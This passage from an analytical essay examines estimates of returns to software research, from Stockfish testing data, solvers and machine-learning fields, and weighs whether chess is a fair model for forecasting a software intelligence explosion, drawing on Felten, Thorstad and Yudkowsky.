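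The 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 0.53 to 1.12, so the data are consistent with values on both sides of the threshold. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the result weak evidence against runaway progress.

Simply dividing annual efficiency growth (55%) by annual growth in testing (23%) gives r = 2.4, far above the fitted estimate of 0.83. This simpler method is valid only if growth has already settled at its long-run rate. According to the fitted law, it has not, because 23% annual growth in testing could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, and most of the past growth came from an early period of easy gains. The estimate of 0.83 therefore depends on whether the slowdown that the model fits to a noisy series is real.

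The evidence that testing mattered at all is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but Erdil and colleagues consider it weaker than they would like. They also could not rule out reverse causation, because developers may run more tests when a promising idea appears.

### How the Elo conversion changes r

The conversion from Elo to compute affects the result more than any other step. Suppose a patch adds 10 Elo points. If a doubling of compute is worth 70 points, the patch is equivalent to

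2^(10/70) = 1.10 times the compute.

If a doubling is worth only 20 points, the same patch is equivalent to

2^(10/20) = 1.41 times the compute.

Halving the number of Elo points per doubling means every measured gain contains twice as many doublings of efficiency. The fit then gives half the value of β and the same λ, so r doubles.

| Elo points per doubling of compute | A 10-point patch equals | Stockfish's r |
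|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1.07 times the compute | 0.83 |
| 82 | 1.09 times | 1.0 |
| 70 | 1.10 times | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.41 times | 4.1 |

The same ratings and tests would put r above 1 if the calculation used the chess programmers' usual figure of 70 points instead of 99. The standard error of 0.15 does not include this uncertainty. The measured gain per doubling also varies widely with speed and openings, so no single constant suits the whole record.

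Converting Elo points to efficiency at a constant rate can also make a ceiling on Elo gains look like a shortage of ideas. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative testing doubles Stockfish's efficiency, so r is 1. As play improves, the first doubling of efficiency adds 100 Elo points, the second 50 and the third 20. An analyst who counts every 100 points as a doubling will record 1, 0.5 and 0.2 doublings, and will wrongly conclude that r averaged 0.57 and was falling, when r stayed at 1 and each doubling of efficiency added fewer Elo points.

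Using the correct, smaller value for a doubling near the ceiling removes this bias but magnifies measurement errors. If a doubling is worth only 5 points, an error of 2 points in a version's rating changes its estimated efficiency by a factor of 1.3. The gains between versions and the value of a doubling should also come from matches with the same openings and time limits.

Matching versions by thinking time avoids the conversion, but the result can still depend on the length of the games. The software gain from Stockfish 14 to 17 was about 2.6 doublings in ten-second games and 4 in one-minute games. Both figures reflect the same research effort, so the simple ratio of growth rates would be about one and a half times as high in the slower games.

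### What a test run measures

The number of test runs is an imperfect measure of research effort. One idea may need a single test or dozens, and a run that adjusts a few settings counts as much as one that tries a new method. The count also omits work done outside the project, such as general research on neural networks. Erdil and colleagues point out that an analyst could reasonably count either only the people working on top chess engines or every researcher working on game-playing programs. The narrower group can grow much faster when a field is new, which would lower the estimated r.

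Tests also use compute, which is a problem for the argument about fixed hardware. A test game with a ten-second limit takes just as long when the engine is twice as efficient. More efficient AI could supply more ideas for patches, but a fixed set of computers could not test proportionally more of them unless the developers accepted shorter games or fewer games per test. The Stockfish estimate therefore measures returns to testing, which might barely grow in the fixed-hardware scenario people apply the estimate to.

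Computers also got faster while software improved, and some new methods are useful only on faster machines, as the experiments with old and new SAT solvers showed. Epoch AI suggests that hardware progress lets researchers explore more complex algorithms, so software might improve more slowly without it. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* raises the same concern about language models. Much of their measured efficiency gain may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scales, and much of the rest from better data. An analyst who credits the whole gain to research effort would overestimate r for fixed hardware.

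### Four estimates from one data point each

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for two kinds of solver and two areas of machine learning. For these fields they had only an average growth rate for efficiency, not a year-by-year record, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Type of efficiency | Median r | 90% interval |
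|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | Training compute | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | Amount of experience needed | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT | 1997–2018 | 2 years | Solving time | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | Solving time | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

One growth rate can't determine λ, β and θ, so the researchers started with a very broad range of possible values, under which r had a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5. They then gave more weight to the values that would have made the observed growth likely. This narrows the range considerably, but one data point isn't enough to check whether the law itself fits the field.

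The SAT estimate is the highest and has the weakest basis, because its two-year doubling time is an assumption rather than a measurement. Erdil and colleagues took the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years and assumed, on the weak evidence of the time-leap experiment, that algorithms had kept pace.

For linear programming, the estimate of r depends on the period chosen. Bixby's figures for 1988 to 2004 imply a doubling time of 16 months, not 6.3 years. This would give a much higher r unless the number of researchers was also growing several times as fast in those years.

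The estimates also measure different types of efficiency. The argument about artificial researchers concerns the compute needed to run them, because reducing it allows more copies to run. The two solver estimates measure something close to that, but in fields unlike modern AI. The other two come from modern AI but measure the compute or experience needed for training, so converting those savings into a number of researchers requires a further assumption.

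### How forecasters use the estimates

Forecasters disagree about which of these fields deserves the most weight. Epoch AI gives the most weight to Stockfish because its data are the best. Eth and Davidson prefer computer vision because it is closer to current AI. They consider the chess and solver results less relevant, partly because the chess algorithms do not depend on deep learning, although Stockfish has used a neural network since 2020.

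Eth and Davidson adjust the computer vision estimate of 1.4 upward to a range of roughly 1 to 4. They reason that the original estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training run, and that AI systems become more capable as well as cheaper. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would be fixed. They give a 30% to 60% chance that software progress would accelerate on its own after AI had fully automated AI research.

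Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, sets out the adjustments one at a time.

| Adjustment | Reason | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | More efficient training also yields more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Developers also improve AI after its main training | 4 |
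| Reduce by a quarter | Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers could no longer exploit larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | The easiest improvements would be gone by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the starting one only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. Without the two upward adjustments, r would fall from 1.4 to about 0.4. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

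Their model also includes a ceiling on software efficiency. Each time efficiency doubles, r falls by a fixed amount, reaching zero at the ceiling. Progress can therefore accelerate at first and slow down later. They estimate a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress.

### Compute limits and the case for experiments

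A more basic objection is that a large supply of researchers may have too little compute for their experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula in which labour and compute only partly substitute for each other. If both start at 1 and have equal weight, the pace of progress is

(½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where L is labour and K is compute for experiments. With ρ = −0.2, the first term vanishes as labour grows without limit, and the pace rises to (½)^(−5), or 32 times its starting value. Extra researchers would then make progress much faster, but could not keep accelerating it.

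Nobody has established the value of ρ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that compute and labour are strong substitutes under one model and strong complements under another. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the limited data suggest software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they have to.

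Ho, who co-wrote the Stockfish estimate, later reached a similar conclusion with Parker Whitfill. Their central estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models were between 1.2 and 1.9. But compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending at leading AI companies. Under a common economic model, if labour grew and compute did not, r would fall to labour's share of its value, about a third, which would put all three estimates between 0.4 and 0.6.

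Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the law holds for very fast growth. Economists developed it for research inputs that grow by a few percent a year, and it implies that an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of historical data will add little, and they propose experiments instead. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover. Another would test whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones, but few organisations can afford a training run at the largest scale.

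The first experiment would be much cheaper to run on a chess engine. Teams of AI agents could start from the same old version of Stockfish, with separate limits on how many ideas they may propose and how many games they may play. The agents would need to be unfamiliar with later versions, but their training data probably include Stockfish's public code.

### Two estimates from 2026

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. Averaged across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality would then take 2^(−0.39), or 76%, as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

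4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months,

by which time progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. This assumes that r doesn't fall and that nothing else holds progress back. For two of the three fields, the 90% interval for r extends below 1.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the current strength of the feedback instead of assuming full automation. They measure AI capability with an index combining many benchmarks. By their calculation, progress would start to accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, and that it has been rising. The calculation is rough because it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, but it doesn't require applying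 a figure from chess or computer vision to AI research as a whole.

### From more researchers to better ones

The parameter r describes the effect of changing the amount of research effort. In the Stockfish data, more effort meant more test runs rather than a new kind of developer, so we can't use the estimate to infer what a researcher better than any human would achieve.

To use r for that purpose, we have to assume that better researchers are equivalent to some larger number of ordinary ones. Let m be the number of times the effective workforce doubles when software doubles in efficiency. Effort is then proportional to A^m, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λm−β), and progress accelerates if

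r × m > 1.

If developers use greater efficiency only to run more copies of the same AI, m is 1. Chan and colleagues also use 1 when developers use the gain to build more capable AI, but they call this assumption potentially questionable. They note that an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case m would be higher. Forethought uses 2 for gains in training efficiency, a compromise between 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity.

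With Stockfish's r of 0.83, progress accelerates only if m is above 1.2. Research would therefore slow down under the first assumption and speed up under Forethought's. None of the evidence for m comes from researchers better than the best humans, so applying it to them assumes that the exchange rate between quality and quantity holds beyond the human range. The rate could rise if some problems need an insight that no number of human-level researchers would reach, much as a vote among copies of one Go program cannot correct a mistake they all make. It could fall towards zero if the better researchers spend most of their time waiting for the same experiments.

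## Judging whether a game is a fair model of research

An estimate of r from chess is useful for forecasting AI only if improving an AI system resembles improving a chess engine. Both sides accept that chess ratings have risen roughly with the logarithm of compute, but they disagree about what this implies for a machine that designs its own successor.

### The argument from chess

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Felten challenged that certainty in January 2018, in the Princeton CITP post that contained his graph of steadily rising chess ratings. He asked what would happen if designing machines were like chess, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence produced only linear gains in its ability to design other machines. Machine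 intelligence would then grow barely faster than linearly.

Felten found it very plausible that machine design follows the same pattern as chess, but he did not claim to know that it does. He called this a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how much more a computer can achieve with more resources. In his view, the plausibility of the pattern put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts an explosion.

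*Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, a LessWrong post, applies the same rule more widely. Its author added half a megabyte of memory to a home computer in the late 1980s and, much later, 2,048 megabytes to another. The second upgrade was about four thousand times larger but felt no more useful, because each doubled the computer's memory.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses chess as part of his case against the claim that machine intelligence will keep accelerating until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He cites the study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that compute grew exponentially and performance at best linearly in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. Thorstad also points out that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million-fold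 between 1972 and 2022, and doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Logarithmic returns can still produce large gains. At the historical rate for chess, 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, multiplying compute by 33 million adds about 1,800 points, the difference between a beginner rated 1000 and a player near the top of the human list.

Thorstad's other main argument is that good ideas become harder to find because people find the easy ones first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad also warns against extrapolating from a period of fast growth. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth slowed.

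### Yudkowsky's reading of the same record

Yudkowsky (2013) had already considered the chess argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, in a simple form he calls the "intelligence fizzle". An AI puts w units of work into improving itself and gets back log w. It adds this to its original effort and tries again, getting log(w + log w). With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the returns are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so improvement has practically stopped by the third round.

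Yudkowsky accepts that exponentially more compute gives a fixed chess program linearly more search depth and rating, but he notes that programs also improved through better software. Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second, while Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. This comparison overstates the software gain because it leaves out the work of Deep Blue's special chess chips.

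Yudkowsky's more important objection is that chess is one of many records of growth, and they have different shapes. World output has grown roughly exponentially, and chip makers turned exponentially growing investment into exponentially faster chips. He argues that no single law covers all these cases, so nobody should pick a favourite and apply it to AI. He proposes modelling the causes instead, which for chess means treating progress as a function of computing resources and the time engineers have spent on the algorithms.

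In all these records, the engineers had ordinary human brains, so the curves may change once the engineers themselves improve. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that an observed relation between inflation and unemployment could break down when policy changed. Yudkowsky's example is a computer chip that doubles in speed every 18 months. If the researchers run on those chips, the second doubling takes 9 months, the third takes 4½, and the infinite series of doublings finishes in 36 months. He does not believe that figure, but he thinks faster researchers should speed up progress.

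In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky insists that an invalid argument against an intelligence explosion remains invalid even if no explosion is possible. The chess argument also has to be valid whether or not its conclusion is true, and the way to check is to write down its assumptions.

### Three equations with the same logarithm

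Let A be a machine's intelligence, measured as the compute an older program would need to match it. Felten assumes that the machine's ability to design successors grows as log A, and that this ability determines how much intelligence it adds per year:

dA/dt = k log A.

The logarithm changes slowly, so A gains nearly the same amount each year. After a long time T, A has grown roughly as T log T.

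Now suppose that design ability still grows as log A but determines the percentage by which A improves:

d(log A)/dt = k log A.

If we write R for log A, this becomes dR/dt = kR. R therefore grows exponentially, and A is the exponential of an exponential:

A = exp(R₀ e^(kt)).

Felten argued in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that growth could not be a true mathematical singularity, in which a quantity becomes infinite. That argument would not rule out doubly exponential growth, in which A stays finite at every time.

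The third version adds the fishing problem. Each percentage gain becomes harder as A rises:

d(log A)/dt = k log A / A^β.

To solve it, let B = A^β. Then log B = β log A, and the equation turns into

dB/dt = k log B,

which is Felten's equation again, with B in place of A. B grows roughly as T log T, so A grows roughly as (T log T)^(1/β), which is close to a power of time. With β = 0.5, this is a little faster than the square of time.

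In the table below, A starts at 10 and initially grows by 10% a year in all three cases.

| Years | Fixed amounts | Percentages | Percentages, with ideas getting harder (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 22 | 35 | 26 |
| 50 | 90 | 590 million | 320 |
| 100 | 197 | about 10^77 | 1,660 |

All three columns assume logarithmic returns to intelligence in design, so we can't tell from the phrase "logarithmic returns" whether to expect an explosion. The first column is the third equation with β = 1, so Felten's version in effect assumes that each doubling of intelligence makes the next percentage gain twice as hard.

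The units of A also matter. If A were an Elo rating instead of an amount of compute, T log T growth would be slightly faster than the linear growth chess programs have shown for decades. The compute an old program needs to keep up would then grow faster than exponentially.

### What the records support

Game and solver records support using percentages. Developers usually measure an algorithmic improvement by the factor it cuts from the compute needed, and successive factors multiply. The records also give some support to dividing by A^β, since the fitted β for Stockfish was about 0.48, which is closer to the third equation than to the first.

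Thorstad's evidence on computer chips supports the same conclusion. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about every two years, or roughly 21.5 times, while the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18. Research effort must therefore have risen about 18-fold to maintain that pace. If human researchers added a fixed number of transistors per unit of effort, 18 times the effort would have added 18 times as many per year, but the number added per year actually rose about three million-fold.

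The same figures show that progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. Effort doubled about 4.2 times while transistor counts doubled 21.5 times, so the equivalent of r for chips was about 5. Falling productivity does compound over many rounds of improvement, as Thorstad says, but here the gains compounded much faster. The figure of 5 describes the past and includes investment in factories, which a self-improving program could not expand quickly. Thorstad adds that transistors are now about ten times as wide as an atom, so the pace cannot continue indefinitely.

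We cannot tell from these records whether design ability grows as log A. The chess graph relates computing progress to playing skill, and Stockfish does not write better patches when it has more time to search. Thorstad makes a similar objection to the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that intelligence and design ability differ, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing machines. If intelligence is a poor guide to design ability, chess skill is probably no better.

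Self-play training is the closest thing in games to self-improvement. It took AlphaZero from random moves to superhuman chess within hours, and then progress levelled off. But self-play changed only the network's weights. People chose the network's design and the learning method, and a self-improving AI could revise both.

More efficient software could also increase design ability by letting the same computers run more copies of an AI. If total design ability grew only as log A, a million copies would accomplish little more than one, as Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario assumes. The law behind r instead uses effort raised to a power, which is 0.39 for Stockfish.

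Stockfish's record doesn't show whether the rate of progress follows a power law or a logarithmic curve as effort increases. Testing grew about tenfold over the period studied, which would make progress about 2.5 times as fast under a power law with an exponent of 0.39. A logarithmic curve could fit both ends of this range equally well. For a million-fold increase in effort, however, the power law predicts progress about 220 times as fast, while the logarithmic curve predicts about 10 times. Nobody has data for the range that matters for an intelligence explosion, which is where the two forms differ most.

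### Capped results and costly gains

A chess player can do no better than win, but a researcher who solves one problem can start on another. This difference also affects the value of having more copies of a machine. In the comments on Princeton CITP's third post, a reader, Michael Morehouse, asked why progress would not be explosive if machines stopped growing "up" and started growing "out". Felten replied that we could already make any number of near-perfect chess machines, but that more of them would hardly change human life. Morehouse answered that copies of a machine good at running an economy would be different.

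But performance on many individual research problems is capped too. A theorem needs only one correct proof. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* discusses face and image recognition systems, whose error rates can't fall below zero. Another reader of the third post observed that progress on such a measure slows as only the hard cases remain, and that researchers then move on to harder problems. The reader suggested counting how quickly previously unsolvable problems become solvable. This would be a better measure for research, but it requires a way to compare the difficulty of new problems.

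A cap on results is separate from the cost of each gain, as these examples show.

| Task | Limit on the result | Cost of further gains |
|---|---|---|
| Playing 9×9 Hex | Perfect play | Each equal gain in rating takes the same multiple of training compute, until play is nearly perfect |
| Solving SAT by trying every assignment | None on the size of the problem | Each added variable doubles the work |
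| Solving a linear program in time n³ | None on the size of the problem | A problem ten times as large takes 1,000 times the work |
| Proving a given theorem | One complete proof | Unknown in advance |

Hex and SAT both have logarithmic returns here, although only Hex has a ceiling. So even if research has no nearby ceiling, each advance could still take many times the effort of the last. And the fact that a game program stops improving when it reaches the ceiling is no reason to expect research gains to take more and more effort.

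### Four more differences

Chess differs from physics in that chess players face opponents who improve. In the engine experiments that doubled both sides' time, each further gain had to come against a stronger copy of the engine, so the shrinking gains partly reflect the strength of the opposition. But the remaining research problems can get harder even if nature stays the same, and this slows progress in a similar way. Solvers also have no opponent, yet some of their measured returns are logarithmic. Some research does have an opponent, such as bacteria that evolve resistance to a drug or attackers who look for holes in new security software.

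Researchers can also change the question, whereas a chess player must find a move in the position on the board. If an exact solution takes too much time or money, an engineer may accept an approximate one or redesign the product to avoid the problem. Yudkowsky emphasises that a rational agent invests where returns are highest and looks for ways around obstacles. The average return across all possible projects would then be a poor guide to what such an agent achieves. This flexibility has limits. Someone who needs a treatment for a particular disease can't work on an easier disease instead, and researchers can't change the laws of physics, just as players can't change the rules of chess.

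Feedback often comes faster in games than in research. An engine developer can play thousands of games overnight, but a drug trial may take years. Thorstad notes that if nine tenths of a process becomes arbitrarily fast and the rest stays the same, this bottleneck limits the whole process to at most ten times its original speed. If a ten-month project includes four months of experiments, even instant thinking would only shorten it to four months, making it 2.5 times as fast.

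Yudkowsky agrees that some sciences are limited by their instruments. Doubling astronomers' thinking speed might not speed up their work, because they would still have to wait for telescope time. But he notes that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that they are limited more by researchers' time than by equipment. Better researchers could also learn more from existing data or build faster instruments, though building them takes time. Mathematics needs no laboratory, so the proofs of 2026 are weak evidence about fields that need one.

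Finally, a chess game has only one winner, while many people can use the same discovery. When Kasparov played the rest of the world, he apparently read the other side's discussion forum, according to a note Yudkowsky added to his account, so the World's shared analysis also helped him. In engine development, sharing usually helps everyone, and Yudkowsky thinks open-source chess programs sped up progress for that reason. This made him take more seriously a future in which many AI projects advance together. Secrecy, patents and prizes can make research more like a contest, where a small lead may bring a disproportionate reward.

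### The best case on each side

People who cite chess can also point to several unrelated fields in which huge increases in compute produced modest gains, and to falling research productivity in fields such as medicine and agriculture, so their argument doesn't depend on research resembling a game. Games also leave out slow experiments, so returns in research could be worse. *Scientific stagnation* raises difficulties with the objection, but still calls diminishing returns one of the most plausible reasons why there might be no recognisable Singularity. Yudkowsky himself suspects that in many fields, exponentially greater investment now yields a roughly constant amount of progress per year.

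Critics and defenders explain declining research productivity differently. Thorstad attributes it to problems getting harder, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove it. Yudkowsky blames much of it on human institutions and on the difficulty of transferring knowledge between brains, a difficulty machines could avoid by copying a skilled researcher directly. Publication counts and budgets can't separate these causes, because harder problems and badly organised researchers would both lower output per person.

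The critics' best evidence comes from human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans have achieved far more than four times as much. Yudkowsky sees no sign in the fossil record that each improvement in our ancestors' brains took ten times as long as the last. This counts against the idea that greater intelligence always requires exponentially more resources. But this is only one case, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that some of the human advantage may come from language and accumulated knowledge. Those could be one-time gains that a more intelligent machine would not repeat.

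Felten's argument shows that Good was wrong to say an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" occur, because self-improvement could have strongly diminishing returns. It doesn't show that an explosion is unlikely, because no evidence supports its inference from playing skill to design ability. Thorstad has a stronger case because he relies on falling research productivity as well as on chess. But he argues against growth that continues over many orders of magnitude. His evidence is weaker against a period in which AI makes three years of progress in one, which would require much less growth.

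### A checklist, with two examples

The questions below apply to any claim that a game is a good model of some research task. The two example tasks are making an existing program run faster without changing its output and deciding which line of research a laboratory should pursue for the next ten years.

| Question | Speeding up a fixed program | Choosing a research direction |
|---|---|---|
| What are the input and the output? | Work or compute spent, and running time | Effort spent comparing directions, and the value of later discoveries |
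| Does the result improve the system that did the work? | Only if that system uses the program | Possibly, if the research is about AI |
| Is there a nearby limit? | Often, because the program needs some minimum time | Unknown, because someone can propose a new direction |
| How does the cost of further gains change? | A tester can measure it at several budgets | There are few repeated measurements |
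| Does the task get harder? | Yes, as the easy savings run out | Yes, as others explore the obvious directions |
| Can the researcher change the question? | Hardly, because the output must stay the same | Yes, since the task is to choose the question |
| How quick and clear is the feedback? | Minutes, plus tests for errors | Years, with no record of what the rejected directions would have yielded |
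| Who can use the result? | Anyone who runs the program | The whole field, if the laboratory publishes |

Speeding up a program resembles a game in most of these respects. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds to run, and one routine accounts for 90 of them. Doubling the speed of that routine cuts the total to 55 seconds, a second doubling cuts it to 32.5, and a third to about 21. No improvement to the routine can bring the total below 10 seconds. A superhuman programmer working only on this routine would soon have little left to gain, like an engine near perfect play. To do better, the programmer would have to redesign the rest of the program.

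Game records are a good source of methods for this task, such as trying several budgets, keeping the computer fixed and checking the output on unusual inputs, where a faster program's mistakes may go unnoticed. The numbers from games are less likely to carry over, since they differed widely even between board games with similar learning algorithms. If the program trains AI models, speeding it up may also allow more experiments. The growth equations then apply to the whole research process, although there is a limit to how fast this one program can run.

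Games are a poor model of choosing a research direction, mainly because the feedback is so different. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on when people become real experts. It lists chess masters and weather forecasters among the professions that perform well, and intelligence analysts and stock brokers among those that perform badly. Forecasters face the same kind of task repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, whereas analysts face different situations each time and may never find out. A laboratory director, or an AI system learning to do the director's job, is in a position closer to the analyst's.

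More skill may still help a great deal. The same paper describes a forecasting tournament on world events in which the best participants predicted outcomes 300 days ahead as accurately as the others did 100 days ahead. But it also cites a long study of political and economic forecasts in which experts' long-range predictions were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. The paper concludes that prediction has real limits, but that nobody has shown that humans are close to them.

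A useful test would be to have AI systems of different strengths rank past research proposals, using only information available at the time, and compare the rankings with what the funded projects produced. The systems must not have learned the outcomes in training, and the test could not score proposals that nobody funded. Unlike chess games, though, it would measure how the quality of research choices changes with capability.
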